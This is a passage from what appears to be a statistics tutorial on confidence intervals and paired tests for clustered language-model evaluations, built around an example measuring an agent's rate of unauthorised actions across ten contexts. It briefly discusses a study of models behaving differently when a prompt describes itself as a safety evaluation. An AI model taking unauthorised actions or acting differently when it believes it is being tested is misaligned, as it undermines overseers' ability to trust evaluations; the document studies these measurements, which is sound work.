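One common error is to merge repeated draws of the same context. This can happen when the code selects every row whose context number is in the drawn list, or groups the rows by context number after resampling. In the replicate above, contexts 1 and 4 should each count twice. If the code averages the eight distinct contexts instead, the original arm's rate is 34% rather than 43%. Over all replicates, merging them lowers this arm's standard error from 0.119 to 0.095. To prevent this, the evaluator can give each draw a new number, so that the two copies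 of context 1 are treated as separate contexts. The evaluator can also count how often each context was drawn and use the counts as weights, as Wang and colleagues do.

Another mistake is to resample the two arms separately. If one draw picks the contexts for the original arm and a second draw picks those for the changed arm, the difference between the arms also includes differences between the two sets of contexts. In the example, this raises the standard error of the difference from 0.075 to 0.152. Sorting the data by arm and calling a general-purpose bootstrap function on each part has the same effect. Running the code on two identical copies of one arm can reveal the mistake, because the difference should be zero in every replicate.

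Running more replicates reduces only the random error of the simulation and doesn't add data, though some evaluators treat it as if it did. With 2,000 replicates, each end of the interval for the difference would typically vary by about 0.4 points between runs, and with 10,000 by about 0.2 points. The standard error of the difference stays at about 0.075 (7.5 points) regardless of the number of replicates. Ten contexts allow only 92,378 distinct combinations of draws, so a million replicates would mostly repeat the same ones.

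## Intervals when contexts are few or the outcome is rare

The percentile interval for the original arm ran from 17% to 64%, much wider than the pooled interval of 30% to 50%. The percentile interval is still too narrow, because the evaluator has only ten contexts to estimate the variation between contexts from.

### Why few contexts make intervals too narrow

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate would have 95% coverage if the standard error were known exactly. The evaluator has to estimate it from the spread of the context rates, and ten contexts may happen to vary less than the population they came from. The estimated standard error is then too small, often in the same studies where the estimated rate is far off. The *t* distribution allows for this with a multiplier larger than 1.96, which depends on the number of contexts minus one.

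A percentile interval is further flawed because its width reflects the bootstrap standard error, which is too small by the factor √((*C* − 1)/*C*) derived in the previous section. The table shows how both errors affect a nominal 95% interval when the context rates follow a normal distribution.

| Contexts | Correct multiplier | Coverage with 1.96 | Approximate coverage of a percentile interval |
|---|---|---|---|
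| 5 | 2.78 | 88% | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 92% | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 94% | 93% |
| 30 | 2.05 | 94% | 94% |

The number of rollouts doesn't appear in the table. More rollouts make each context's rate more precise, but the evaluator still has only ten rates to estimate their spread from.

The simplest fix is to treat the ten context rates as ten observations and use the *t* multiplier. For the original arm, this gives 0.40 ± 2.26 × 0.126, or 12% to 68%. For the difference between the arms, it gives 0.14 ± 2.26 × 0.079, or −4 to 32 percentage points. This interval for the difference includes zero, unlike the pooled and percentile intervals.

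The *t* interval assumes that the average of the context rates is roughly normally distributed. This is reasonable for the original arm, whose rates spread from 0 to 1, but doubtful for the difference, because two contexts account for most of the effect. The methods below either relax this assumption or extend the correction to statistics other than means.

### The cluster jackknife

The jackknife measures how much the result depends on each context:

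1. Leave out one context, with all its rollouts in both arms, and recompute the statistic.
2. Put it back and do the same for every other context.
3. Add up the squared distances of the *C* results from their average, multiply by (*C* − 1)/*C*, and take the square root.

The result is a standard error, which the evaluator combines with the *t* multiplier. For a plain average of context rates, it exactly matches the standard error from the usual formula, 0.126 in the original arm. The method is more useful for statistics without a simple formula, such as the relative fall in unauthorised actions, which was 35%. Leaving out context 1 lowers it to 23%, and leaving out context 3 raises it to 44%. The ten leave-one-out results give a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so the *t* interval for the relative fall runs from −5% to 75%.

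### The cluster bootstrap-t

The *t* multiplier comes from a table that assumes normality. The bootstrap-t instead estimates the multiplier from the data, so it can adapt to skewness:

1. Compute the statistic and its standard error from the real data.
2. Draw contexts with replacement, as in the ordinary cluster bootstrap.
3. Compute the statistic and its standard error again from the drawn contexts.
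4. Subtract the real statistic from the new one and divide by the new standard error.
5. Repeat several thousand times and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these ratios.
6. Subtract the upper percentile times the real standard error from the estimate to get the lower end of the interval. Use the lower percentile in the same way to get the upper end.

The replicate from the previous section, which drew contexts 1 and 4 twice, has a difference of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.098. Its ratio is (0.25 − 0.14)/0.098 ≈ 1.12.

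In theory, the bootstrap-t becomes accurate faster than the other methods as the number of contexts grows, but it fails on the ten differences in the example. The two percentiles are −9.0 and 1.66, which give an interval from 1 to 85 percentage points. About 11% of the draws miss both context 1 and context 4, the only contexts with large effects. The remaining differences are all 0 or 0.1, so these draws have very small standard errors and large negative ratios. For example, a draw with one difference of 0.1 and nine zeros has a ratio of −13. In 0.6% of all draws, every difference is zero, so the standard error is zero and the ratio is undefined.

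### The wild cluster bootstrap

The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every context in every replicate and changes the signs of the deviations instead. It tests one candidate value at a time. To test whether the true rate in the original arm could be 10%:

1. Subtract 0.10 from each context's rate.
2. Give each context a random sign, plus or minus with equal probability, and multiply its remainder by that sign. In a regression on single rollouts, all rollouts from the context share the sign.
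3. Add 0.10 back, and compute how many standard errors the new average lies from 0.10.
4. Repeat, and count how often this distance is at least as large as in the real data. That share is the p-value.

The procedure generates data for which the candidate value is true, which econometricians call imposing the null hypothesis. The 95% interval contains every candidate with a p-value of at least 0.05.

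Ten contexts have only 1,024 patterns of signs, so a computer can try them all. For a candidate value of 10%, 64 patterns are at least as extreme as the real data, which gives a p-value of 0.063. Just below 10%, the count drops to 46 and the p-value to 0.045, so the interval's lower end is 10%. The same calculation puts the upper end at 70%.

| Method | 95% interval, original arm |
|---|---|
| Pooled rollouts | 30% to 50% |
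| Cluster bootstrap, percentiles | 17% to 64% |
| Context rates with 1.96 | 15% to 65% |
| Context rates with the *t* multiplier | 12% to 68% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 10% to 70% |

When the candidate difference between the arms is zero, this procedure becomes the sign-flip test of the next section. Random signs work best when the estimate's distribution is symmetric, and the ten differences give little reason to expect symmetry.

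### Simulations with 5 to 30 clusters

The best-known comparison of these methods comes from an economics paper, *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2007). They simulated a regression with one explanatory variable, using between 5 and 30 clusters of 30 observations. Both the explanatory variable and the error were the sum of a part shared by the cluster and an individual part with the same variance, so the error had an ICC of 0.5. For each number of clusters, they generated 1,000 data sets and tested the true value of the coefficient at the 5% level. A correct method rejects the true value in 5% of data sets. If a method rejects it in 13%, the matching 95% interval covers it in only 87%.

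| Method | 5 clusters | 10 clusters | 20 clusters | 30 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary standard error | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Clustered standard error | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard error from the cluster bootstrap | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Percentile interval adjusted for bias and skewness | 16.1% | 10.6% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Jackknife standard error | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
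| Cluster bootstrap-t | 8.1% | 8.2% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

Only the wild cluster bootstrap stays within simulation error of 5% throughout. The rows based on a standard error exceed 5% partly because they use a multiplier of 1.96. In a further run with ten clusters, using a multiplier from the *t* distribution instead lowered the rate from 12.9% to 8.2% for the clustered standard error and from 9.0% to 5.4% for the jackknife. A jackknife standard error with a *t* multiplier is therefore nearly as good here as the wild cluster bootstrap, and easier to compute.

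Cameron and colleagues also varied cluster size. With ten clusters and the multiplier 1.96, the clustered standard error gave rejection rates of 13.7%, 12.6% and 11.5% for clusters of 2, 10 and 100 observations, so fifty times as much data per cluster made little difference. Making the clusters unequal, half with 10 observations and half with 50, raised the rate to 18.3%, compared with 6.1% for the wild cluster bootstrap.

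The choice of method can also change the result on real data. Cameron and colleagues reanalysed the effect of a tax reform on health insurance, with eight years as the clusters. They tested whether an estimated effect of 5.5 percentage points differed from 4. The p-value was 0.043 with the normal distribution, 0.070 with the wild cluster bootstrap, 0.090 with the *t* distribution and 0.209 with the cluster bootstrap-t. They consider 0.209 implausibly large.

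MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) reach similar conclusions from later work in *Cluster-Robust Inference*. They recommend including the wild cluster bootstrap with the null imposed in most analyses of clustered regressions. They also report that, among the standard-error formulas, the jackknife typically gives the most reliable tests, though they sometimes reject the null too rarely.

### When few contexts receive the change

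These recommendations assume that the data contain enough clusters of each kind. In another simulation, Cameron and colleagues took real wage data from American states and assigned half of the states an invented policy that had no effect. With six states, the cluster bootstrap-t rejected the true null hypothesis in only 0.6% of data sets. They attribute this to bootstrap draws that contain only one state with the policy, or only one without it. The regression fits that state perfectly, so its residuals are zero and the standard error becomes very small. This produces extreme t-statistics, which push the threshold for significance far too high. The wild cluster bootstrap, which keeps every state in each draw, rejected it in 6.7% of data sets.

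The clustered standard error can also be much too small. Suppose an evaluator ran the changed arm from only one of ten contexts and the original arm from the other nine. The formula measures each context's distance from the mean of its own arm, which is always zero for the single changed context. The standard error then reflects only the scatter among the other nine and averages about 30% of the correct size, so chance differences would often look significant.

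Random signs don't solve this problem. The lone context's deviation remains in every replicate, either as it was or with its sign flipped, so if there are many unchanged contexts, most replicates look about as extreme as the real data and the test rarely rejects the null hypothesis. MacKinnon and colleagues acknowledge that even the bootstrap they recommend fails in some cases, and suggest that tests based on reassigning the treatment can work in some of those. The ten-context example doesn't have this problem because every context has both arms.

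### A p-value of 0.025 or 0.18

The same failure that spoiled the bootstrap-t interval in the example also occurred in a recent safety study. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt describes itself as part of a safety evaluation. They wrote 20 items, mostly harmful or borderline requests, in two paraphrases each, and presented every paraphrase as an evaluation, as a live user's request and as a neutral request. They sampled seven answers to each version from each of two models, the OLMo-3 base model and its developers' instruction-tuned version, for 84 generations per item and 1,680 in total.

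A logistic regression with standard errors clustered by item tested whether the further training changed the effect of the evaluation wording on harmful compliance, meaning answers that provide the harmful content requested. The interaction was −0.988 (p = 0.025), which suggests that, relative to neutral wording, the evaluation wording reduced harmful compliance more (or raised it less) in the trained model than in the base model. A bootstrap-t that resampled whole items gave a p-value of 0.18. For refusals, the two methods gave similar p-values, 0.050 and 0.062.

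Harmful compliance was rare in the trained model, occurring in 48 of 840 generations. All 48 came from 8 of the 20 items, and 29 came from a single item. Some bootstrap draws leave out most of these 8 items and contain almost no harmful answers. The regression's standard error then becomes unstable, which inflates the bootstrap ratios. Burnat and Davidson dropped 26 of the 1,000 draws because the regression could not be fitted.

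They attribute the 0.18 to a known fault of this bootstrap when clusters are few and events are rare, and keep 0.025 as their primary result. In support, they report that the interaction was negative in 99.5% of the draws. A Bayesian model with an effect for each item also gave a 95% interval of −1.80 to −0.51, which excludes zero.

They are probably right that 0.18 is unreliable, but 0.025 is doubtful too. With 20 items, using a *t* distribution with 19 degrees of freedom would raise it to about 0.04, and in the simulations above, tests using clustered standard errors with 20 clusters rejected a true value 9.3% of the time. The stable sign is weak support, since draws from the same 20 items tend to repeat whatever pattern those items happen to show. In the ten-context example, no draw can produce a negative difference, yet the *t* interval includes zero. Burnat and Davidson also warn that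 their approximation to the Bayesian model understates the uncertainty when the sample is small. The result is best treated as suggestive until their planned 480-item study is done.

### Small model evaluations and the Bayesian alternative

Few evaluators of language models use the econometric corrections. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals*, examined the intervals evaluators get by relying on the central limit theorem, which justifies the multiplier 1.96 in large samples. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, these intervals extended beyond 100% for some models and shrank to a single point for others.

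They then simulated evaluations with known true success rates. In small samples of independent questions, intervals based on 1.96 standard errors and bootstrap intervals both had coverage well below the stated level. The Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, and a simple Bayesian interval both did well.

A simulation of clustered questions used 2, 6, 20 or 60 clusters of five questions each, with 100 true rates drawn for each number of clusters and 200 data sets generated from each rate. With few clusters, intervals from the clustered standard error and the cluster bootstrap both contained the true rate less often than they should have. Only a Bayesian interval based on a model of the clusters had the right coverage for every number of clusters.

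That model is the beta-binomial. In the language of contexts, it works in two stages. Each context draws its own rate from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with mean μ and a concentration *d*. The number of unauthorised actions in the context's *K* rollouts then follows a binomial distribution with that rate. When *d* is large, all contexts have rates near μ. When *d* is close to zero, almost every rate is near 0 or 1. The ICC follows directly:

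ρ = 1/(1 + *d*)

The variance of a context's count is *K*μ(1 − μ)(1 + (*K* − 1)ρ), which is the binomial variance multiplied by the design effect. The model also gives the probability of every possible count, which the design effect alone does not.

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior, a distribution that describes which values of μ and *d* are plausible before seeing the data. Bowyer and colleagues treat all values of μ between 0 and 1 as equally likely and give *d* an exponential distribution with mean 1. They draw 10,000 pairs of μ and *d* from the prior, weight each pair by the probability of the observed counts given that pair, and resample the pairs according to these weights. The interval spans the middle 95% of the resampled values of μ.

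With few contexts, the interval depends heavily on the prior for *d*. This prior puts 63% of its probability on an ICC above 0.5 and 5% on one below 0.25. That suits the agents described earlier, most of whose ICCs were between 0.5 and 0.8, but it would make intervals unnecessarily wide for a behavior that is about equally likely in every context. An evaluator should report the prior and repeat the analysis with a different one.

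The simulations also favour the Bayesian method, because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same prior that the method uses. This guarantees that its average coverage is correct, apart from numerical error. When they repeated the simulations with other distributions of true rates, the Bayesian intervals were sometimes too wide, but their coverage was generally no worse than that of the standard intervals.

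They didn't include the wild cluster bootstrap or the jackknife, and wrote that they know of no readily available non-Bayesian method for clustered data of this kind. The econometric results suggest that this is too pessimistic, although those simulations used continuous outcomes. In a separate comparison of two models on independent questions, they found that *t* intervals had better coverage than intervals based on 1.96, but dismissed them as too wide to be useful, with widths above 100 percentage points in the smallest samples. That objection is fair with three observations. With ten contexts, the *t* interval of 12% to 68% is wide because the data provide little information about the population.

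### When no unauthorised action occurs

Suppose none of the 100 rollouts from ten contexts contains an unauthorised action. Every bootstrap draw then has a rate of zero, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the true rate may be higher. The clustered standard error, the *t* interval and the jackknife give the same answer, because they all measure the scatter between contexts and there is none.

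An upper bound has to come from the probability of seeing no events. If the 100 rollouts are independent and each has the same rate *p*, that probability is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. It equals 5% when *p* is 3.0%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is 3.0%. If the rollouts from each context either all contain the action or all lack it, there are only ten independent observations, one per context. Setting (1 − *p*)¹⁰ equal to 5% then gives a bound of 26%.

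The 3.0% and 26% bounds are the two extremes for contexts drawn at random from a population. For a given average rate, the chance of seeing no events is smallest when all contexts have the same rate and largest when every context has a rate of 0 or 1. The 26% bound therefore holds whatever the correlation, and extra rollouts from the same contexts can't lower it. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 contexts with no events, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. An evaluator interested only in the average rate across these ten contexts can use 3.0%, because for a given average, differences between fixed contexts can only make a result with no events less likely.

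A beta-binomial model gives a bound between the extremes, but it requires an assumption about the ICC (ρ). If ρ were 0.57, as in the original arm, the bound would be about 11%. With the priors of Bowyer and colleagues, it is roughly 15%. The bound depends largely on the prior because a hundred zeros provide almost no information about ρ.

Kaur advises against replacing the model with an exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) interval based on the effective sample size. The exact interval is defined for a whole number of independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually a fraction. In the original arm, 16.2 effective rollouts would contain 6.5 unauthorised actions. Rounding to 6 out of 16 gives an interval of 15% to 65%, while 7 out of 16 gives 20% to 70%.

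The design effect corrects the variance of an estimate, not the probability of each possible count, and this is a bigger problem than rounding. With no events and a ρ of 0.57, an effective size of 16.2 gives an upper bound of 17%, whereas the beta-binomial model with the same ρ gives 11%. The calculation also treats ρ as known, although the original arm is compatible with effective sizes from 12 to 26. When every score is zero, ρ can't be estimated because the formula divides zero by zero.

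Kaur recommends reporting the exact interval for the nominal counts and a second interval from a beta-binomial model or a regression that allows for clustering. The regression doesn't help when there are no events, for the same reason as the other methods based on scatter. The evaluator can then report 3.0% as the bound assuming independence and 26% as the bound without that assumption, and give the number of contexts next to the number of rollouts.

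## Testing a difference between two conditions in the same contexts

The pooled comparison in the first section assumed 200 independent rollouts and gave a p-value of 0.03 for the fall in unauthorised actions from 40% to 26%. But the evaluator wants a conclusion about the whole log, so the independent observations are the ten contexts, and the test should use one number from each.

### One difference per context

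That number is the paired difference, the context's rate in the original arm minus its rate in the changed arm. As calculated earlier, the ten differences (0.7, 0.1, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, 0 and 0) have a mean of 0.14 with a standard error of 0.079. A paired *t*-test divides the mean by its standard error, giving a *t* statistic of about 1.77. With nine degrees of freedom, the two-sided p-value is about 0.11, and the 95% interval is again −0.04 to 0.32.

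The data are therefore compatible with both a fall of 32 percentage points and a small rise. Two other analyses of the same rollouts give quite different standard errors.

| Analysis | Standard error | Difference divided by standard error | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all rollouts | 0.066 | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| Cluster by context, ignore the pairing | 0.160 | 0.88 | about 0.4 |
| Paired differences | 0.079 | 1.77 | 0.11 |

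The second row combines the clustered standard errors of the two arms as if each arm had its own ten contexts. The variance of a difference between two means has a third term, which that row leaves out:

Var(original − changed) = Var(original) + Var(changed) − 2 Cov(original, changed)

In the example this is 0.0158 + 0.0098 − 0.0193 = 0.0063, and the square root is 0.079. The covariance is large because the two arms' rates have a correlation of 0.78 across the ten contexts. If both arms have the same variance and their rates have correlation *r*, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − *r*. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends publishing this correlation with every comparison. A reader can then calculate the paired standard error from the two separate ones.

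Pooling introduces two errors that partly cancel. It divides the variance between contexts by 100 rollouts instead of ten contexts, which makes the standard error too small, and it omits the covariance between the two conditions, which makes it too large. Which error is larger depends on how much the effect varies between contexts. If removing the sentence had lowered the rate by the same amount in every context, the correct standard error would have been about 0.047, and the pooled estimate of 0.066 would have been too large.

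Running more rollouts from each context makes the error from pooling worse. If the evaluator had run 100 rollouts per arm from each context and seen the same rates, the ten differences and the paired p-value of 0.11 would be unchanged. But the pooled *z* statistic would rise from 2.1 to 6.7, which looks like overwhelming evidence.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* also gives a paired version of its clustered formula, which an evaluator can apply to single rollouts. Within each context, the evaluator numbers the rollouts in each arm and subtracts each changed score from the original score with the same number. For the 100 results, the formula gives 0.075, or 0.079 after the correction for ten contexts. The numbering doesn't affect the result, because the formula uses only each context's total.

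### The sign-flip test

The *t*-test assumes normality, which is doubtful for these ten differences for the reasons given in the previous section. The sign-flip test instead assumes that each difference would be distributed symmetrically around zero if removing the sentence had no effect in any context. Both arms would then be random batches of rollouts from the same distribution, so swapping their labels within a context would reverse the sign of that context's difference and give an equally likely data set. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how many give a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one.

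Fisher first proposed this test. *Multiple testing* (2026) explains it with data on the heights of paired maize plants, where 15 pairs allow 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations.

The ten-context example is much smaller than it looks. Six of the differences are zero, and reversing the sign of zero does nothing, so only contexts 1, 2, 4 and 6 matter. They allow 16 combinations:

| Mean difference | Sign combinations |
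|---|---|
| 0.14 or −0.14 | 2 |
| 0.12 or −0.12 | 4 |
| 0.10 or −0.10 | 2 |
| 0.04 or −0.04 | 2 |
| 0.02 or −0.02 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 |

Only two combinations reach 0.14 in either direction, so the p-value is 2/16 = 0.125, the smallest that four nonzero differences can produce. It would have been the same even if the changed arm had had no unauthorised actions in those four contexts.

With *C* nonzero differences, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2*ᶜ*. For five contexts this minimum is 0.0625, so the result can't be significant at the 5% level, however large the effect and however many rollouts the evaluator runs. For six contexts it is 0.031, which requires all six differences to have the same sign, and for ten it is 0.002. A one-sided test halves these figures, but the evaluator has to choose the direction before seeing the data.

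This limit affected *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which compared an audio model with human judges on up to eight altered recordings at a time. Seven of the 48 comparisons were significant when judged by intervals that ignored the pairing, but only two were significant under a paired test. Each of those two had eight disagreements, all in the same direction. Three of the other five comparisons each had only five disagreements, also all in the same direction, which gives a p-value of 2/2⁵ = 0.0625.

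*Randomization Tests under an Approximate Symmetry Assumption* (Canay, Romano and Shaikh, 2017) develops a general theory of such tests for estimates that are only approximately symmetric. *On the implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models* (Cai, Canay and colleagues) describes how to use them in regressions with as few as five clusters. With five, a two-sided sign-flip test can still reject at the 10% level.

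For larger studies, software draws random combinations instead of trying them all. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* enumerates every combination for up to 20 programming tasks and draws 100,000 at random for 36 tasks. The real combination has to be counted along with the random draws, because otherwise the p-value could be zero. With 10,000 draws, as in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the smallest possible p-value is 1/10,001.

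Very small differences can greatly change the sign-flip p-value. Suppose more rollouts revealed that the ties in contexts 3, 5 and 7 were really falls of one percentage point each. Seven nonzero differences would then point the same way, and the p-value would drop from 0.125 to 2/128, or 0.016. If one of the three were a rise instead, it would be 0.0625. The paired *t*-test would give about 0.10 in both cases. To guard against overreading such a result, *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) recommends claiming an improvement only if a bootstrap interval lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05. The ten-context example fails the second condition.

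### When symmetry fails

Symmetry is guaranteed if the change has no effect in any context, but not if the effects only average zero. Suppose that, across the log, removing the sentence lowers the rate by 10 points in nine contexts out of ten and raises it by 90 points in the tenth. The average effect is zero, but a random sample of ten contexts has a 35% chance of including none of the contexts where the rate rises. With enough rollouts to measure each rate precisely, all ten differences would be 0.1, the p-value would be 0.002, and the evaluator would conclude that removing the sentence makes the agent safer. The *t*-test fails in the same way, because such a sample contains no evidence of the missing contexts.

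*Robust testing in generalized linear models by sign-flipping score contributions* (2019) proves that if the contributions are symmetric, the test's error rate stays at or below the chosen level in samples of any size. Without symmetry, the guarantee holds only as the sample grows. The test can't rule out rare but serious harm from the change, so an evaluator with ten contexts should consider whether such harm is possible.

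A paired test can also mislead when the score depends on something other than the property of interest. Majhi (2026), in *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations*, used sign-flip tests to study how the internal representations of image classes separate as a neural network trains. The first measure of overlap was in units of length, so it grew as the network's features spread out. Of 12,375 paired tests, 5,633 were significant, and every significant change in the first pass through the training data was in the wrong direction. With a measure that didn't depend on scale, 2,707 were significant. An evaluator could make a similar mistake by counting unauthorised actions per rollout when the change being tested also makes rollouts longer.

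### Testing only these ten contexts

The evaluator might instead ask whether the sentence makes a difference in these ten contexts, the narrower estimand from the section on independent observations. Only the noise between rollouts then counts. The values of *p*(1 − *p*) sum to 0.98 in the original arm and 1.04 in the changed arm, so the standard error of the difference is

(1/10) × √((0.98 + 1.04)/9) ≈ 0.047

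The *z* statistic is 0.14/0.047 ≈ 3.0, and the p-value is about 0.003.

A permutation test gives a similar answer without assuming a normal distribution. Within each context, it randomly reassigns the 20 rollouts, ten to each arm, and then recomputes the mean difference. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance alone produces when the sentence has no effect in any of the ten contexts. Rollouts never move between contexts, so differences between contexts can't influence the result. For the example, an exact calculation gives a p-value of 0.009.

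The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test is a shortcut for the same idea. If a context has *m* unauthorised actions among its 20 rollouts, random dealing puts *m*/2 of them in the original arm on average, with variance *m*(20 − *m*)/76. Summed over the ten contexts, the expected number is 33 and the variance is 6.32. The evaluator observed 40, so

*z* = (40 − 33)/√6.32 ≈ 2.79

This gives a p-value of 0.005, which is smaller than the exact p-value because the formula treats a whole-number count as continuous. Contexts 8, 9 and 10 add nothing to either total because they have no unauthorised actions to divide between the conditions.

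So the same data give a p-value of 0.009 for these ten contexts and 0.11 for the log, and both are correct. There is strong evidence that the sentence affects the agent in at least some of the ten contexts, mainly 1 and 4. But a new draw of ten contexts might contain more like these two or none, and the larger p-value includes that uncertainty. An evaluator could write: "Removing the sentence reduced unauthorised actions in the ten contexts tested (p = 0.009). The data do not establish a reduction on average across the log (p = 0.11)."

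The two tests rely on different symmetries. Permuting within a context requires its rollouts to be interchangeable when the change has no effect, which separate random seeds ensure. Flipping whole contexts allows any correlation within them but requires independence between them. *Asymptotic Validity and Finite-Sample Properties of Approximate Randomization Tests* (2019) makes the same distinction for regression errors. It adds that with a small, fixed number of clusters, flipping whole clusters works only if the clusters are alike in a certain way. This requirement disappears if the errors are also interchangeable within clusters.

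Neither test detects effects that cancel. *Instability Floors* (2026), a paper on fairness audits of clinical agents, simulated effects of equal size whose direction alternated from case to case. A signed paired test had almost no power to detect them. A result near zero is therefore weak evidence that a sentence has no influence, and the evaluator should also look at the individual differences.

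### McNemar's test on rollouts matched by number

McNemar's test compares two conditions on the same items when each item has a single yes-or-no result per condition. It ignores items where the conditions agree and tests whether the rest split evenly between the two. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) applied it to Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on the 10,042 questions of the HellaSwag benchmark. Gemma alone was right on 295 questions, and Llama alone was right on 249. The usual approximation gives a p-value of 0.049, and the exact version, which treats the 544 disagreements as fair coin flips, gives 0.054.

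The test would suit a study with one rollout per arm from each context. With ten rollouts per arm, the rollout numbers are arbitrary unless rollouts with the same number share random draws (the subject of the next section). Without shared draws, original rollout 3 has no more in common with changed rollout 3 than with changed rollout 8, so an evaluator has no basis for matching rollouts by number and running the test on 100 pairs.

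The result then depends on the order of the rollouts. In the example, the pairs in which only the original rollout contains an unauthorised action always outnumber the opposite kind by 14, but the split varies from 14 against 0 to 24 against 10. The exact p-value ranges from 0.0001 to 0.024 and is about 0.01 for a typical random order. Every order gives a significant result because the test treats the 100 pairs as independent, although they come from only ten independent contexts.

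The test is valid for a claim about these ten contexts alone if the evaluator fixes the matching before seeing the scores. It is still a poor choice because the permutation test uses the same rollouts and doesn't depend on an arbitrary order.

For a claim about other contexts, there is a version of McNemar's test that allows for clustering. *Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* needed it because each patient and relative answered several questions, so their paired answers weren't independent. Durkalski and colleagues devised the formula. In the notation of contexts, with *d*ᵢ as the paired difference in context *i*, it is

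χ² = (Σ*d*ᵢ)²/Σ*d*ᵢ²

The matching no longer affects the result, because it doesn't change *d*ᵢ. In the example, χ² is 1.4²/0.76 ≈ 2.58, which gives a p-value of 0.11, consistent with the paired *t*-test.

### Overlapping intervals and repeated tests

Another mistake is to conclude that a difference isn't significant because the two arms' intervals overlap. If both arms have the same standard error, *s*, their 95% intervals overlap until the rates are 3.92*s* apart. But a difference of 2.77*s* is significant for independent arms, and about 1.3*s* is enough for paired arms with the example's correlation of 0.78. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, which gave five language models the same 100 items on orthodontics, avoids this mistake by treating each model's interval as descriptive. It bases claims about differences on the items where two models disagree.

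Some evaluators run a separate test in each context and report the significant results. If the change has no effect, ten independent tests at the 5% level have up to a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest remedy, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. *MRI-Eval* (2026) uses it to compare two models in nine categories of questions. Holm's method, used in the orthodontic study, is less strict. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on, stopping at the first result that isn't significant.

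In the ten-context example, Fisher's exact test for a two-by-two table gives a p-value of 0.003 for context 1 and 0.057 for context 4. Multiplying by ten raises the p-value for context 1 to 0.03, which is still significant. The evaluator can claim an effect in that context, but the result isn't evidence about the average in the log. In the comparison of audio judges, none of the results remains significant after the same correction. The two strongest each have a p-value of 0.008, which becomes 0.38 after multiplying by 48. The paper calls its significant results hypotheses to confirm.

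### Rankings on MMLU-Pro

Comparing models has the same structure, with questions in place of contexts and models in place of arms. Kotawala compared each of the ten highest-ranked models on one MMLU-Pro leaderboard with the next. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice benchmark with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the benchmark has enough questions to detect a gap of that size with 80% power at the 5% level. The gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors, so it can be statistically significant and still unresolved. Four of the nine gaps were unresolved when all questions were treated as independent.

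But one model may beat another mainly in certain subjects, which makes the paired differences within a subject correlated. The median ICC was only 0.001, but with about 859 questions per subject, even that gives a design effect of 1.9. After allowing for this correlation, six gaps were unresolved. The table shows the two that became unresolved and a third that was unresolved from the start. We calculated the last two columns from Kotawala's figures.

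| Ranks compared | Gap (points) | ICC of the differences | Design effect | Standard errors from zero, unclustered | Standard errors from zero, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 6.6 | 0.036 | 31.5 | 14.8 | 2.6 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.9 | 0.007 | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.9 | 0.001 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |

With 14 subjects, the *t* multiplier is 2.16, so the gap between the fourth and fifth models is still significant, but the other two gaps no longer are. The gap between the fifth and sixth models had an unclustered p-value of 0.00006.

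Kotawala presents this as a sensitivity analysis, and the results depend on the grouping. Assigning questions to 14 random groups brought the count back to four. Splitting each subject in half gave five. Grouping the questions into four levels of difficulty left all nine gaps unresolved, but this grouping is questionable because Kotawala measured difficulty by the ten models' own scores. All models tend to get the same result on very easy or very hard questions, so the grouping itself makes the differences similar.

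Whether to cluster by subject depends on the claim. If the ranking is only about these 14 subjects, the data include all of them, so the unclustered test is appropriate by the argument of Abadie and colleagues. A claim that one model is better at academic questions in general also covers other subjects, so it requires the clustered test.

### Shared draws in a social-engineering benchmark

In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could protect people from rental scams. They wrote 20 scenario families, each with 15 versions of a conversation, 12 of them fraudulent. They gave each model every conversation twice, once message by message and once as a complete transcript. One measure was how often the model identified what was wrong, such as a contact with no authority over the property.

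Conversations from one family share a property, a company and an application process, so Xu and colleagues resampled whole families. They used the same 10,000 draws for all models and paired comparisons. In each replicate, the live and transcript scores therefore came from the same 20 families, and subtracting one from the other preserved the pairing.

| Model | Live, % (95% interval) | Transcript, % (95% interval) | Paired difference, points (95% interval) |
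|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 11.7 (6.7 to 16.7) | 4.2 (0.8 to 8.8) | 7.5 (1.7 to 13.3) |
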